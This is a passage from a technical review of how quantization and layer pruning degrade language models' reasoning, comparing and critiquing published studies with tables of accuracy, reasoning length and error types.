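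Larger models in the Qwen family mostly lost less accuracy, but the 70B Llama lost more than the 32B Qwen at every setting below 8 bits. A deployer with limited memory should compare a compressed large model with an uncompressed small one. The two 32B models at 3 bits each take up about as much memory as the 7B Qwen at 16 bits, but they scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

Losses were much larger on harder tests. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B lost 0.4 points on both GSM8K and MATH-500 but fell from 73.3% to 58.3% on the competition problems. The most extreme result came when Liu and colleagues converted the 70B Llama's weights, activations and cache to MXFP4. Its score fell from 94.1% to 89.5% on GSM8K and from 59.2% to 6.7% on the competition problems, so a deployer who tested only school mathematics would have missed the larger loss.

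Liu and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning produces more fragile models than distillation, but their evidence is too thin to support a general rule. It comes from one pair of models, QwQ-32B and the distilled Qwen 32B, and which of them lost more depended on the quantization method. With 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ lost 15 points on the competition problems and the distilled model lost 10. With GPTQ, QwQ lost less than 1 point and the distilled model lost 4. QwQ also held up better with everything quantized to 4 bits.

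*A Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the work on Ascend chips and found similar results. The losses were about 1 point for the 14B Qwen at 4 bits and 6 points for the 7B at 3 bits.

### The half-million-evaluation study

The best-known evidence that quantization does little harm comes from Red Hat, a software company that sells tools for running AI models. In October 2024 its researchers reported that over half a million evaluations of quantized Llama 3.1 models showed no discernible difference from the originals on average. None of those models writes a long chain of thought. The peer-reviewed version, *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024), added some models that do.

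The tests covered Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights in three formats: 8-bit floating point (FP8) for weights and activations, 8-bit integers for both, and 4-bit integers for weights only. On a set of standard tests including MMLU and GSM8K, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original score on average and the 4-bit versions kept 99.36%. On a harder set, every version kept at least 96%. The 405B model in FP8 solved 95.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 96.0% for the original.

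Kurtić and colleagues blame careless conversion for some of the damage others had reported. An earlier study found that the 405B model scored 10 points lower on the harder tests with 8-bit integers than with FP8. Kurtić's team cut that gap to 0.7 points by using better settings.

For long reasoning, they used the same six distilled DeepSeek models as Liu and colleagues. They collected 20 answers to each question from the 2024 competition, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

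| Model | Competition score, original | FP8 | 4-bit weights | Three-test average kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 30.1 | 29.8 | 24.6 | 93.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 50.9 | 98.3% |
| Llama 8B | 49.3 | 50.8 | 46.3 | 97.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 66.7 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 99.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 69.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 99.5% |
| Llama 70B | 67.8 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 98.3% |

FP8 raised about as many scores as it lowered, so it is fair to call it effectively lossless. Four-bit weights lowered all six models' competition scores, most of them slightly. Kurtić and colleagues summarize the results as over 99% recovery except for the smallest models at 4 bits, but only the 14B and 32B models reached 99% at 4 bits. The 1.5B model kept 93.5% of its three-test average but lost 18% of its competition score, so the average understates the worst loss.

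Repeating each question 20 times matters because the competition scores varied by 4 to 9 points between runs. Liu and colleagues seem to have used one answer per problem, since their AIME scores are all whole multiples of 1/120. Their problem set is four times as large as a single year's, so their scores should vary about half as much, but a change of less than 6 points is still weak evidence of a real difference. In their tests, 4-bit GPTQ weights lowered the 70B Llama's score on these problems by almost 12 points, while Kurtić and colleagues found a loss of 2. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a carefully converted model. Chance could also explain most of the 1- and 2-point losses in Liu and colleagues' table, but 4-bit AWQ lowered all seven models' average scores, which would rarely happen by chance.

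### Correctness Agreement

Because flips can leave an average unchanged, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose Correctness Agreement (CA), the share of questions that both versions get right. For $M$ questions,

$$\text{CA} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}[\text{original right on } m \text{ and quantized right on } m].$$

If both versions score 60%, CA can range from 20%, when the questions they solve overlap as little as possible, to 60%, when they solve the same questions.

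Rababah and colleagues used llama.cpp to convert four models of 3 to 8 billion weights into eight formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and ran three multiple-choice tests on them. CA barely changed between 8 and 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B's CA on ARC, a school science test, was 0.573 at both 8 bits (Q8_0) and 4 bits (Q4_K), then fell to 0.552 at 3 bits and 0.502 at 2 bits.

They conclude that quantized models behave quite differently from their originals even at high precision. Their best CA was 0.682, for a 6-bit Mistral-7B on ARC, and they equate this with a flip rate of 31.8%. That is a mistake, because the remaining 31.8% includes questions that both versions got wrong. The flip rate is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the CA, which here is 0.808 + 0.710 − 1.364 = 0.154, about half their figure.

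Even 15% may be too high. Between the original and the 8-bit version, ARC accuracy fell from 74.1% to 62.8% for Llama-3.2-3B but rose from 59.4% to 69.9% for Vicuna-7B. Both scores then stayed nearly flat down to 4 bits. Perplexity also rose by about a quarter at 8 bits, then changed little until 3 or 2 bits. Eight-bit rounding is very unlikely to cause changes like these. A difference in test software or prompts between the originals and the llama.cpp versions would explain them better. Comparisons among the quantized versions are more trustworthy, and they show stable performance down to 4 bits and clear damage at 2.

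The study also looked at which attention weights changed most. Attention compares a query computed from the current token with the keys of earlier tokens, then reads the values of those that match. At 3 bits, the weights that produce queries and keys shifted far more than those that produce values or the layer's output. This suggests that compression first disturbs which tokens the model attends to, but llama.cpp's formats store some parts of the model more precisely than others, which may account for some of the difference. The main measure of change, the KL divergence between weight distributions, was also much higher at 3 bits than at 2, although the 2-bit models performed worse, so it is a poor guide to how much a change in weights affects performance.

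### Languages other than English

Methods such as GPTQ rely on sample text, which is usually English. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, converted two 3-billion-weight models to 3 bits with GPTQ and English samples. In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity rose to 1.35 times its original value on English text, 1.64 times on French, 3.49 times on Korean and 4.37 times on Arabic.

On a translated version of MMLU, Qwen's accuracy fell by about 22 points in both languages, from 64.7% to 41.8% in English and from 50.0% to 28.1% in Korean. The loss in English was severe even though English perplexity rose only modestly. Since guessing scores 25%, the model kept 42% of its advantage over guessing in English and only 12% in Korean.

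Thomas then repaired the models by training a small correction for each language, which adds 0.12% to the number of weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, the corrections closed 69% of the perplexity gap in the other languages but only 17% of the accuracy gap. In Qwen, they closed about 63% and 28%. Someone who checked only perplexity after this repair would think most of the damage was gone.

Thomas attributes the difference between the two models to where the errors arise. Llama's worst layers were in its first half, so later layers had already built on the bad values, while Qwen's worst layers were nearer the output. In Llama, correcting only the first half did recover more perplexity than correcting every layer, but that experiment didn't measure accuracy, so it can't confirm the explanation for the accuracy gap. The training procedure may also contribute, because it rewarded the corrections for predicting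 text, which is what perplexity measures.

The language gap has causes besides English sample text. In one comparison in *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026), 4-bit GPTQ with English samples raised perplexity by 13% in English and 73% in Hausa. Plain uniform 4-bit rounding, which uses no sample text, raised it by 14% in English and 42% in Hausa. Choosing better samples can therefore reduce the gap but probably won't close it. Larger models may suffer less. Thomas cites a study that found no such harm in a moderately quantized 70B Llama.

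*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) found the largest losses for small models in chemistry and physics (about 7.5% each) and mathematics (5.6%). Losses were larger on tasks translated from another language than on tasks originally written in the test language. Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, lost only 1% on native Swahili questions.

### Long inputs and long answers

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama and Qwen models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. In most of their tests, the model had to find one or more facts hidden in a long text. Both 8-bit methods lowered the average score across all tasks by less than 1 point, AWQ by 1.8 points, 4-bit GPTQ by 2.7, and NF4 (the format from *QLoRA*) by 6.9.

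The averages combine very different results. On fact-finding in 26 languages, NF4 lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by 59 points but raised Qwen-2.5-72B's by 0.6. Neither the format nor the models' sizes would have predicted this difference. Mekala and colleagues note that NF4 is the default 4-bit option in Hugging Face's and vLLM's software, so a deployer could easily end up using it with Llama-3.1-70B.

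The damage generally grew with the length of the input. Kurtić and colleagues found little damage, with the 4-bit 70B Llama's long-input score falling only from 83.3 to 82.2, partly because that score averaged results for inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They also used a tuned form of GPTQ. Mekala and colleagues' test of reasoning about whole novels can't show whether reasoning suffers more than fact-finding, because the unquantized models scored only around 30%. Guessing would score 25%, so their scores had little room to fall.

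In another test, the models had to write short biographies. Llama-3.1-70B gave no checkable facts in 29% of cases at 16 bits and in 52% with NF4, and a reader would probably interpret the lack of such facts as caution.

Newer tests show that input length matters, but the size of the effect differs between them. In *AlignQuant* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to retrieve a line from a long list. The quantized versions performed alike on short inputs, but at 51,000 tokens the original scored 48% and the AWQ version 31%. *TileQuant* (2026) reports a much smaller gap on the same kind of test at 43,400 tokens, with 47% for the original and 44% for GPTQ. Both papers promote a new method, which gave the researchers little reason to tune the older ones carefully.

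Long answers can be more of a problem than long inputs in models that use a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of earlier text that is updated with every token. *ReplaySSM* (2026) tested a 4-bit version of this state in several models. With inputs of about 130,000 tokens and answers of at most 81, scores stayed within 0.3 points of the high-precision version. On hard mathematics problems that need long answers, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B lost 8 points on the quarter of problems with the shortest original answers and 66 on the quarter with the longest. This would fit with rounding errors building up as the model writes, but harder problems also tend to need longer answers, so difficulty may explain part of the increase. *STEPQuant* (2026) found near-zero accuracy on competition mathematics for a Kimi model with a simple 4-bit state.

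Quantization has mixed effects on agents, which carry out tasks through many steps and tool calls. According to *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), Dong and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1 to 3% on planning and tool use but by 10 to 15% on realistic applications. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents can keep their final scores while using tools differently and failing in different ways. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), the 4-bit version of a Qwen model scored anywhere from 50 points above to 35 points below the 8-bit version, depending on the prompt. A single agent test is therefore weak evidence that quantization does or doesn't harm agents.

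### Why "4-bit" predicts little

A seller could truthfully describe several versions of the distilled Llama 70B as "4-bit" even though their scores differ widely. In Liu and colleagues' tests, quantizing only the weights to 4 bits with AWQ lowered the model's average score by 2.6 points. When the activations and cache were also quantized to 4 bits, the score fell by 3.4 points with FlatQuant, 30.2 with QuaRot and 31.3 with MXFP4.

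The sample text can matter as much as the method. The 1.5B Qwen, converted to 3 bits with GPTQ, averaged 28.3 with Wikipedia samples and 38.1 with mathematical reasoning samples. With AWQ, the difference was under 2 points.

Developers can also prepare a model for low precision during training. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI did this with its open gpt-oss models by keeping the expert weights, which make up over 90% of the model, in MXFP4 in the later stages of training. The same format ruined the distilled Llama's competition score, but OpenAI's models could adapt to the rounding as they trained, and OpenAI quantized only the expert weights. Liu and colleagues quantized the Llama after training, including its activations and cache.

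*Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a similar choice by Moonshot AI, which found that ordinary quantization often causes large losses in models whose answers include long reasoning. Moonshot therefore used quantization-aware training to prepare the expert weights for 4-bit integers, which roughly doubled generation speed. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent tester, puts the trillion-parameter model at about 594 GB, compared with just over 1 TB for its 8-bit predecessor. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that Moonshot and OpenAI both kept attention, embeddings and the output layer at higher precision.

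Large models released in 2026 continue the pattern. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a 284-billion-parameter model with experts in 4-bit floating point and most of the rest in FP8. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a copy of Kimi K3's model card, lists MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, again with quantization-aware training.

For such models, the 4-bit version is the original. Moonshot reports all of K2 Thinking's benchmark results at 4 bits, so a buyer gets the model that Moonshot tested. Outsiders can't tell from these results how well a 16-bit version would have done, and they can't test one unless the developer releases it. Converting the model again, to another format or fewer bits, can still damage it.

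Even models trained to work at low precision can lose much of their ability in competition mathematics while their scores on ordinary tests fall only slightly. *ThinkBit* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to work at no more than 2.6 bits per weight. Its average on seven ordinary tests fell from 74.3 to 70.6, but its score on competition mathematics fell from 73.6 to 40.9. The paper also tested a Bonsai model from the company PrismML, a version of Qwen3-1.7B whose weights take only three values. It averaged 55.0 on the seven tests, against 58.9 for the original, and beat the original on a coding test, but scored only 1.4 on competition mathematics, against 41.4.

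Few direct comparisons exist for the largest models. Llama-3.1-405B is the largest model in the studies above with a published 16-bit comparison, but it doesn't write long chains of thought. Among models that do, the largest with such a comparison has 70 billion weights. *QDA* (2026) uses newer models, including GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, and a stronger design. Its main mathematics test has 63 recent competition problems with 32 answers to each, which should make losses of a few points easier to detect.

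The table below lists typical and extreme results. The models reasoned in writing before answering GPQA's multiple-choice questions, so the usual method of scoring the options directly might have shown a smaller loss.

| Setting | Loss | Would perplexity or multiple-choice scores have shown it? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 weights and activations | About 1% or less on average, including long reasoning | Almost nothing to show | Kurtić and colleagues |
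| Tuned 4-bit weights, 14B to 70B | 1 to 2 points on competition mathematics | Probably not, since the change is within the noise of most tests | Kurtić and colleagues |
| Tuned 4-bit weights, 1.5B | 5.5 of 30 points on competition mathematics | Partly: GPQA fell by 2 points | Kurtić and colleagues |
| 3-bit AWQ weights, QwQ-32B | 15 points on competition mathematics, 0.4 on GSM8K | GPQA fell by only 2.5 points; perplexity often rises visibly at 3 bits | Liu and colleagues |
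| MXFP4 throughout, applied after training, Llama 70B | 52 points on competition mathematics, 5 on GSM8K | Yes: GPQA fell by 27 points | Liu and colleagues |
| At most 2.6 bits, with training, Qwen3-14B | 33 points on competition mathematics | Partly: MMLU fell by 7 points | *ThinkBit* |
| 3-bit weights, Korean text, Qwen2.5-3B | 22 points on translated MMLU | Yes, but English perplexity would have greatly understated it | Thomas |
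| NF4 weights, long inputs, Llama-3.1-70B | Up to 59 points on fact-finding | Probably not, because both checks normally use short texts | Mekala and colleagues |

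## Studies that examine the written reasoning

Several groups have classified the mistakes in compressed models' written solutions to find out where the solutions go wrong, which accuracy scores don't show. They mostly had another model read the solutions.

### Right answers that the model abandons

In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues at Meta quantized five of the seven reasoning models that Liu and colleagues had tested. The damage was worst in the smallest, the distilled Qwen with 1.5 billion weights. These are its results on the 500 problems of MATH-500:

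| Version | Accuracy | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Wrong answers | Right answer found, then abandoned | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 5,156 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit weights, GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,813 | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4 bits throughout, FlatQuant | 66.4% | 8,041 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,444 | 265 | 139 | 52% |

The last two columns count cases of what Lotfi and colleagues call overthinking, in which the correct answer appears in the chain of thought, but later text casts doubt on it and the solution ends with a different answer or none. They labeled some of the wrong solutions by hand and the rest with GPT-5, using a prompt they had tuned until GPT-5's labels matched theirs more than 95% of the time.

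One problem is to find the largest eight-digit number in base 2 and express it in base 10. The original model adds up the powers of two, gets 255 and finishes in 1,124 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ version gets 255 the same way, but then continues with "Wait, but maybe 'eight-digit' means something else?" It tries one odd reading of the question after another for 5,494 tokens and never gives a final answer.

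With AWQ, abandoned answers account for 120 of the 193 additional errors. Even if every abandoned answer were counted as correct, the AWQ version would score 74.8% and the original 89.4%, a gap of almost 15 points. With GPTQ, abandoned answers doubled, but other errors also nearly doubled, from 53 to 103, so overthinking accounted for about the same share of errors as in the original.

According to a web summary of the paper, arithmetic and logical errors stayed roughly flat under quantization, but this is hard to reconcile with the totals. With AWQ, errors other than overthinking rose from 53 to 126. If the summary is right, most of that increase must be in the one remaining category, which combines formatting faults, invented conditions and anything else.

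The labeling rule may also inflate the count of overthinking cases. GPT-5 had to label a response as overthinking whenever the correct answer appeared in the reasoning but was not the final answer. A 23,000-token text that tries many candidate answers is more likely to include the correct one by chance than a 5,000-token text.

### Why words like "wait" become more common

Lotfi and colleagues gave the original model and the 3-bit AWQ version the same text and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at every position. They averaged the divergence for each token the quantized model chose. It was largest for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and smallest for digits, brackets and other mathematical symbols. The divergence also correlated strongly with the original model's uncertainty, meaning how widely that model spread its probability over possible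 next tokens (rank correlation 0.92).

Much of that correlation follows from how probabilities work. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and rounding changes the gap between their scores (the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities) by a small amount $d$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

When the two are tied, this gives $0.125\,d^2$. When one has a probability of 0.99, it gives $0.005\,d^2$, so the same rounding noise produces 1/25 as much divergence. Compression therefore doesn't need to affect hesitation words in any special way, because they are common where the original model is uncertain. Lotfi and colleagues found that these words were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates at uncertain positions as elsewhere.

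Calculations may still be unreliable despite the low average for mathematical tokens, because that average can include a few doubtful digits among thousands of nearly certain ones.

Lotfi and colleagues also tested whether hesitation words cause the problem. At every step, they subtracted a fixed penalty, ranging from 0.5 to 4 across tests, from the scores of 50 such words. A penalty of 1 cuts a word's odds against any unpenalized word to 37% of their original value. In the 1.5B model, the reasoning became 12 to 23% shorter on average across six quantized versions and five benchmarks, while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The largest improvement on MATH-500 came with 3-bit AWQ, where accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2% and abandoned answers fell from 139 to 58. Raising the scores of the same words made the reasoning up to 445% longer and cut accuracy by up to 34%.

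The controls are weaker than they look. Penalizing 50 random tokens had almost no effect, but the list includes tokens such as "goalie" and "REUTERS", which a model would hardly ever use in a mathematics problem. Penalizing the 50 tokens with the lowest divergence made the reasoning up to 41% longer and cut accuracy by up to 9.5%. Lotfi and colleagues take this as a sign that these tokens don't cause the damage, but the list includes the markers that end the reasoning and the text, as well as the word "boxed", which introduces the final answer, so the penalty made it harder for the model to stop. A better control would penalize ordinary words that are as common as the hesitation words.

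Even so, the results in both directions are good evidence that hesitation words affect how long the model writes and that much of the extra text in the smallest model is useless. It is doubtful that these words explain the damage in larger models, because the penalty also helped the original models. With the best penalty for each version, the average gap across the five benchmarks between the original 1.5B model and its 3-bit AWQ version narrowed from 19.5 to 15.5 points. The gap stayed at 14.5 points in the 8B Llama and widened in the other three models, including the 14B Qwen, where it grew from 4.0 to 6.7 points.

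### Damage that shows in the length, and damage that doesn't

Overthinking leaves the prose as fluent as before. Every sentence in the 255 example is grammatical, and a reader could mistake the doubts for careful checking. But an answer that takes 4.5 times as many tokens is slower and more expensive, so recording output length can partly reveal this kind of damage.

Longer reasoning is often a weaker sign of lost performance in larger models. With 3-bit AWQ, the 14B Qwen lost only 4.0 points and its reasoning became 14% longer. With 3-bit GPTQ, it lost 5.3 points and its reasoning became slightly shorter. The 8B Llama lost 14.5 points with AWQ while writing only 5% more. Across the 28 combinations of model and quantization method that Lotfi and colleagues tested, larger losses tended to come with longer reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.73), but a deployer has only one combination to judge.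 Liu and colleagues also found longer outputs mainly under aggressive settings and in smaller models.

Length can also increase without a measurable loss of accuracy. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning length in newer models with 4 to 30 billion weights. A 3-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-30B averaged 74.7% on six reasoning tests, against 74.8% for the original, but wrote 19% more. The extra text can cancel out the time saved by producing tokens faster. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B could produce tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the original, but it took 292 seconds to complete one test, against 285 for the original. The study used at most 100 questions per test, so it could have missed an accuracy loss of a few points. The models were also set to always choose the most probable token, which tends to encourage repetition.

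At 2 bits, the loss of reasoning can become obvious. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, found that a 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B solved 17.2% of MATH-500, compared with 92.4% for the original. Only 23.6% of its chains of thought reached the marker that closes the reasoning. Many of the others repeated themselves, some before the model had found any answer and some after.

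Alimaskina and colleagues wrote a program that stops the model when a sequence of 20 tokens appears at least four times in the last 1,024. If the text already contains an answer, the program returns it. Otherwise it runs the problem again on the original model. This raised accuracy to 74.2%, but much of the gain came from the reruns, so 74.2% is a poor measure of what the 2-bit model could solve by itself.

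Their results for Qwen3-32B are closer to a silent loss. The 2-bit version lost 5.5, 5.5 and 11.0 points on three tests of everyday reasoning, although at least 98% of its chains closed normally. A few very long answers raised the average length from 396 to 738 tokens, but the median fell from 333 to 283. A reader could not have detected the damage from the length or form of a typical answer.

Test settings can also hide the loops. On GPQA-Diamond, raising the output limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of the original Qwen3-32B but barely changed that of the 2-bit version, whose answers became much longer. A benchmark with a low limit would have cut those answers off and made the compressed model look more efficient than it was.

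### Right answers with missing steps

A model can also give the right answer without showing how it got there. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) calls this hollow convergence. In one of its examples, a model asked for 15% of 240 restates the question and then gives the answer, 36, with no calculation.

The study collected 30,000 outputs from five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which each answered 2,000 questions at 32 bits, 16 bits and 4 bits (NF4). Llama-3.3-70B then judged whether each right answer included the necessary steps and classified each wrong answer as one of four types of failure.

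Oladri and colleagues report that accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points and describe it as robust. It probably did fall a little. The 4-bit version scored lower than the 32-bit version in all 19 comparisons they list, by 1.2 points on average. Their main interest, though, is the share of hollow answers:

| Model | 32-bit | 16-bit | 4-bit | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 19.2% | Significant change |
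| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 13.8% | 13.6% | Significant change |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 25.8% | 25.0% | No change |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 10.6% | 10.6% | No change |
| Ministral 14B | 30.8% | 30.1% | 30.2% | No change |

Every model gave fewer hollow answers at 4 bits than at 32, which is the opposite of a hidden loss. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the change as an increase. In the 8B Llama, almost all of the drop came between 32 and 16 bits. Meta released that model in 16-bit precision, so a 32-bit copy contains no extra information and should behave almost identically. A difference in prompts, output limits or software between the two runs is more likely to have caused the drop than the change in precision.

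The result for Qwen2.5 is also odd. Its rate fell by a third, yet Oladri and colleagues report no significant change, with a chi-square value of 1.43. This statistic measures how far a set of rates departs from what chance would produce, and here any value above 6 would be significant. The three rates in the table, with 2,000 outputs each, give a value of about 35, so either the rates or the test result must be wrong.

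Oladri and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on size because it appeared in "the two smallest models". But two of the three models they count as unaffected have 7 billion weights, fewer than the affected 8B Llama. Both affected models are Llamas, so model family would explain the pattern at least as well. The 3B Llama's fall from 31.8% to 19.2% is the only change that looks like an effect of quantization.

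They most emphasize a second finding, that 4-bit quantization changes how the 3B Llama fails. "Shortcut collapse", in which the model skips necessary steps, rose from 44% to 78% of its wrong answers. "Confidence snowballing", in which one early error carries through otherwise sound steps, fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. They suggest that the compressed model can no longer sustain a long chain of steps.

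The labels are too unreliable to support this. When a second judge model labeled 600 of the outputs, its labels matched the first judge's on none of the 36 cases of snowballing. Oladri and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the rise in shortcuts as the firmer result, because the judges agreed on 81% of those. But the four failure types together make up all the classified wrong answers, so the share of shortcuts can rise only if the combined share of the other three falls. The judges agreed on 39% of cases in one of those three, 8% in another and none in the third.

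Two people who labeled 300 outputs agreed much more often, on 93% of them, so the categories may be usable. Oladri and colleagues don't report how often the main judge agreed with those people. Some of their published examples also look mislabeled. They list two correct answers as wrong, 150 miles for a car that travels at 60 miles per hour for 2.5 hours and 48 as the total for two boys with 12 and 36 marbles.

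Oladri and colleagues also tested whether simple classifiers could spot hollow answers from the text. The best reached an F1 score of 0.53, where 1 is perfect and flagging every output would score about 0.37. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hollow with the share of hollow answers that get flagged. The best classifier learned something, but not enough to be useful, and they conclude that surface features can't reliably reveal hollow answers. Inconsistent labels could also explain the low score, since all 21 disagreements between the two human labelers were about whether a right answer showed enough steps.

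It's also unclear how much hollow answers matter. They made up less than 3% of outputs on GSM8K, which requires explicit arithmetic, and were most common on tests of logic and school science. If a model has memorized a scientific fact, its answer needs few steps.

### Types of mistake and a small repair

*InfiJanice* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied seven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, none trained to write long chains of thought. It reports that quantization lowers mathematical accuracy by "up to 69.81%". That is the relative loss in the smallest model, whose score on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, fell from 24.0% to 7.2% with 4-bit GPTQ. The 7B Qwen lost 2.9 points with the same method.

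Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the models to write numbered steps so that the solutions would be easier to compare. DeepSeek-R1 then identified the first wrong step in each failed solution and classified the mistake, and four other models voted on whether to accept this result. If fewer than three agreed, two people decided.

The scheme has four categories. A conceptual error is a misunderstanding of the problem or the principle behind it. A method error is a wrong procedure or formula, an execution error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, and a reasoning error is a step that doesn't follow from the previous ones. Adding up the counts for all seven models gives these shares:

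| Type of error | Problems the originals got wrong | Problems only the 4-bit versions got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 61% | 62% |
| Method | 12% | 16% |
| Execution | 12% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 12% | 1% |

Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that quantization mainly harms the ability to carry out procedures and calculations, because the two columns cover different problems. The second column includes only problems that the original model solved. These are easier on average, and procedural and calculation errors may make up more of the failures on easy problems. A fairer comparison would also classify the original model's mistakes on problems that only the 4-bit version solved.

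Li and colleagues explain that the near-disappearance of reasoning errors is also misleading. Their method records only the first mistake in a solution, and quantization adds early slips, so the method misses any faulty logic that comes later.

One of their examples shows how easy such a mistake is to overlook. The problem is to find the fewest miles that someone who walks four miles every third day can walk in February. The original Llama 8B lists nine days, from the 3rd to the 27th, and answers 36. The 4-bit version uses the same method and writes equally clear steps, but it ends its list on the 24th, so it counts eight days and answers 32. Li and colleagues class this as a reasoning error, though it could just as well be a counting error.

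They then tried to repair the 4-bit models. They cut each failed solution off at its first wrong step, had a larger model complete it correctly, and trained the 4-bit model to prefer the correct continuation to its own. They report that as few as 332 examples and three to five minutes of training on one chip restored accuracy to the original model's level.

That was true of 8 of the 14 quantized models on MATH-500. The 4-bit AWQ version of the 3B Llama rose from 29.6% to 36.8%, above the original's 32.4%. But the GPTQ version of the model behind the 69.81% figure fell from 8.6% to 8.4%, while the original scored 16.6%.

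The originals were also a weak baseline. The 7B Qwen solved 72.5% of MATH before the training in numbered steps, but only 41.6% of MATH-500, a sample of similar problems, afterward. The formatting may therefore have reduced accuracy more than quantization did. The originals also didn't receive the repair training, which might have improved them too. The choice of examples does seem to matter. In all four cases that Li and colleagues tested, training on problems the quantized model had failed beat training on random ones by 2 to 6 points.

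### Limits of reading the reasoning

A chain of thought may not reflect the computation that led to the answer. A compressed model could write the same explanation as before while relying on something else, or write a worse one while computing the answer in the same way. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested how quantization affects the faithfulness of short explanations from models with 7 to 72 billion weights. In one test, they added examples to the prompt that biased the model toward a particular answer, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the bias. Across their tests, quantization made explanations less faithful by at most 3.9% on average. This small effect may not carry over to chains of thought thousands of tokens long.

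The penalty experiment by Lotfi and colleagues is less exposed to this problem. They changed which words the model could easily write and measured the effect on its answers, so their result doesn't depend on the text accurately describing the computation.

Most of the labels in these studies come from other models, which can also get the mathematics wrong. The five judges that Li and colleagues used split among three categories for one faulty solution to an inequality, and one judge gave an incorrect value for the bound that the solution had got wrong. Overthinking is also hard to label. The closest category in the scheme by Oladri and colleagues covers solutions that reach the right result and then continue unnecessarily, and their two judge models agreed on only 1 of 13 cases.

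Scores from model judges may also fail to show a decline that people notice. Wang and colleagues asked 48 people to rate explanations from original and quantized models, and the quantized models' explanations were rated up to 8.5% lower for trustworthiness and coherence. A model judge's scores didn't fully reflect this decline, and they correlated weakly or even negatively with the human ratings.

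## Experiments that remove layers or weights

Pruning provided an early example of a model that keeps its knowledge scores while its mathematics gets worse. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole layers from seven open models and trained them briefly on web text to repair the damage. The Llama-2 models kept roughly their original MMLU scores until about half their layers were gone, then fell to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models. But Llama-2-70B's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell as soon as any layers were removed.

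Scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, also fell immediately, so the results don't divide neatly between multiple-choice tests and tests with written answers. The model's average error in predicting ordinary text rose steadily, so a deployer would have seen some change by measuring perplexity but almost none by running only MMLU.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. To check whether the problem was long answers rather than reasoning, they had the model write a chain of thought before answering MMLU questions, and its scores again stayed flat as layers were removed. This is weak evidence, because writing out the reasoning had already lowered the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%.

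### How researchers choose which layers to remove

Each layer adds a correction to a running list of numbers and passes the result to the next layer. If the correction is small, the next layer would receive almost the same input without it, so removing the layer should do little harm. Gromov and colleagues measure the change across a block of layers as the angle between its input $x$ and its output $y$:

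$$d(x,y) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right).$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0.5 if they are at right angles. To remove eight layers, for example, the software finds the eight consecutive layers with the smallest average distance on sample text. Block Influence, a common alternative, scores each layer separately by the similarity of its input and output.

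A simpler method removes layers from the end of the model but keeps the final layer. After repair training, it worked about as well as choosing layers by similarity, but without that training it did much worse.

Similarity, like perplexity, is averaged over sample text, so a layer that barely changes most tokens can look unimportant even if a few digits in a calculation depend on it.

### Retraining a model that has lost a quarter of its layers

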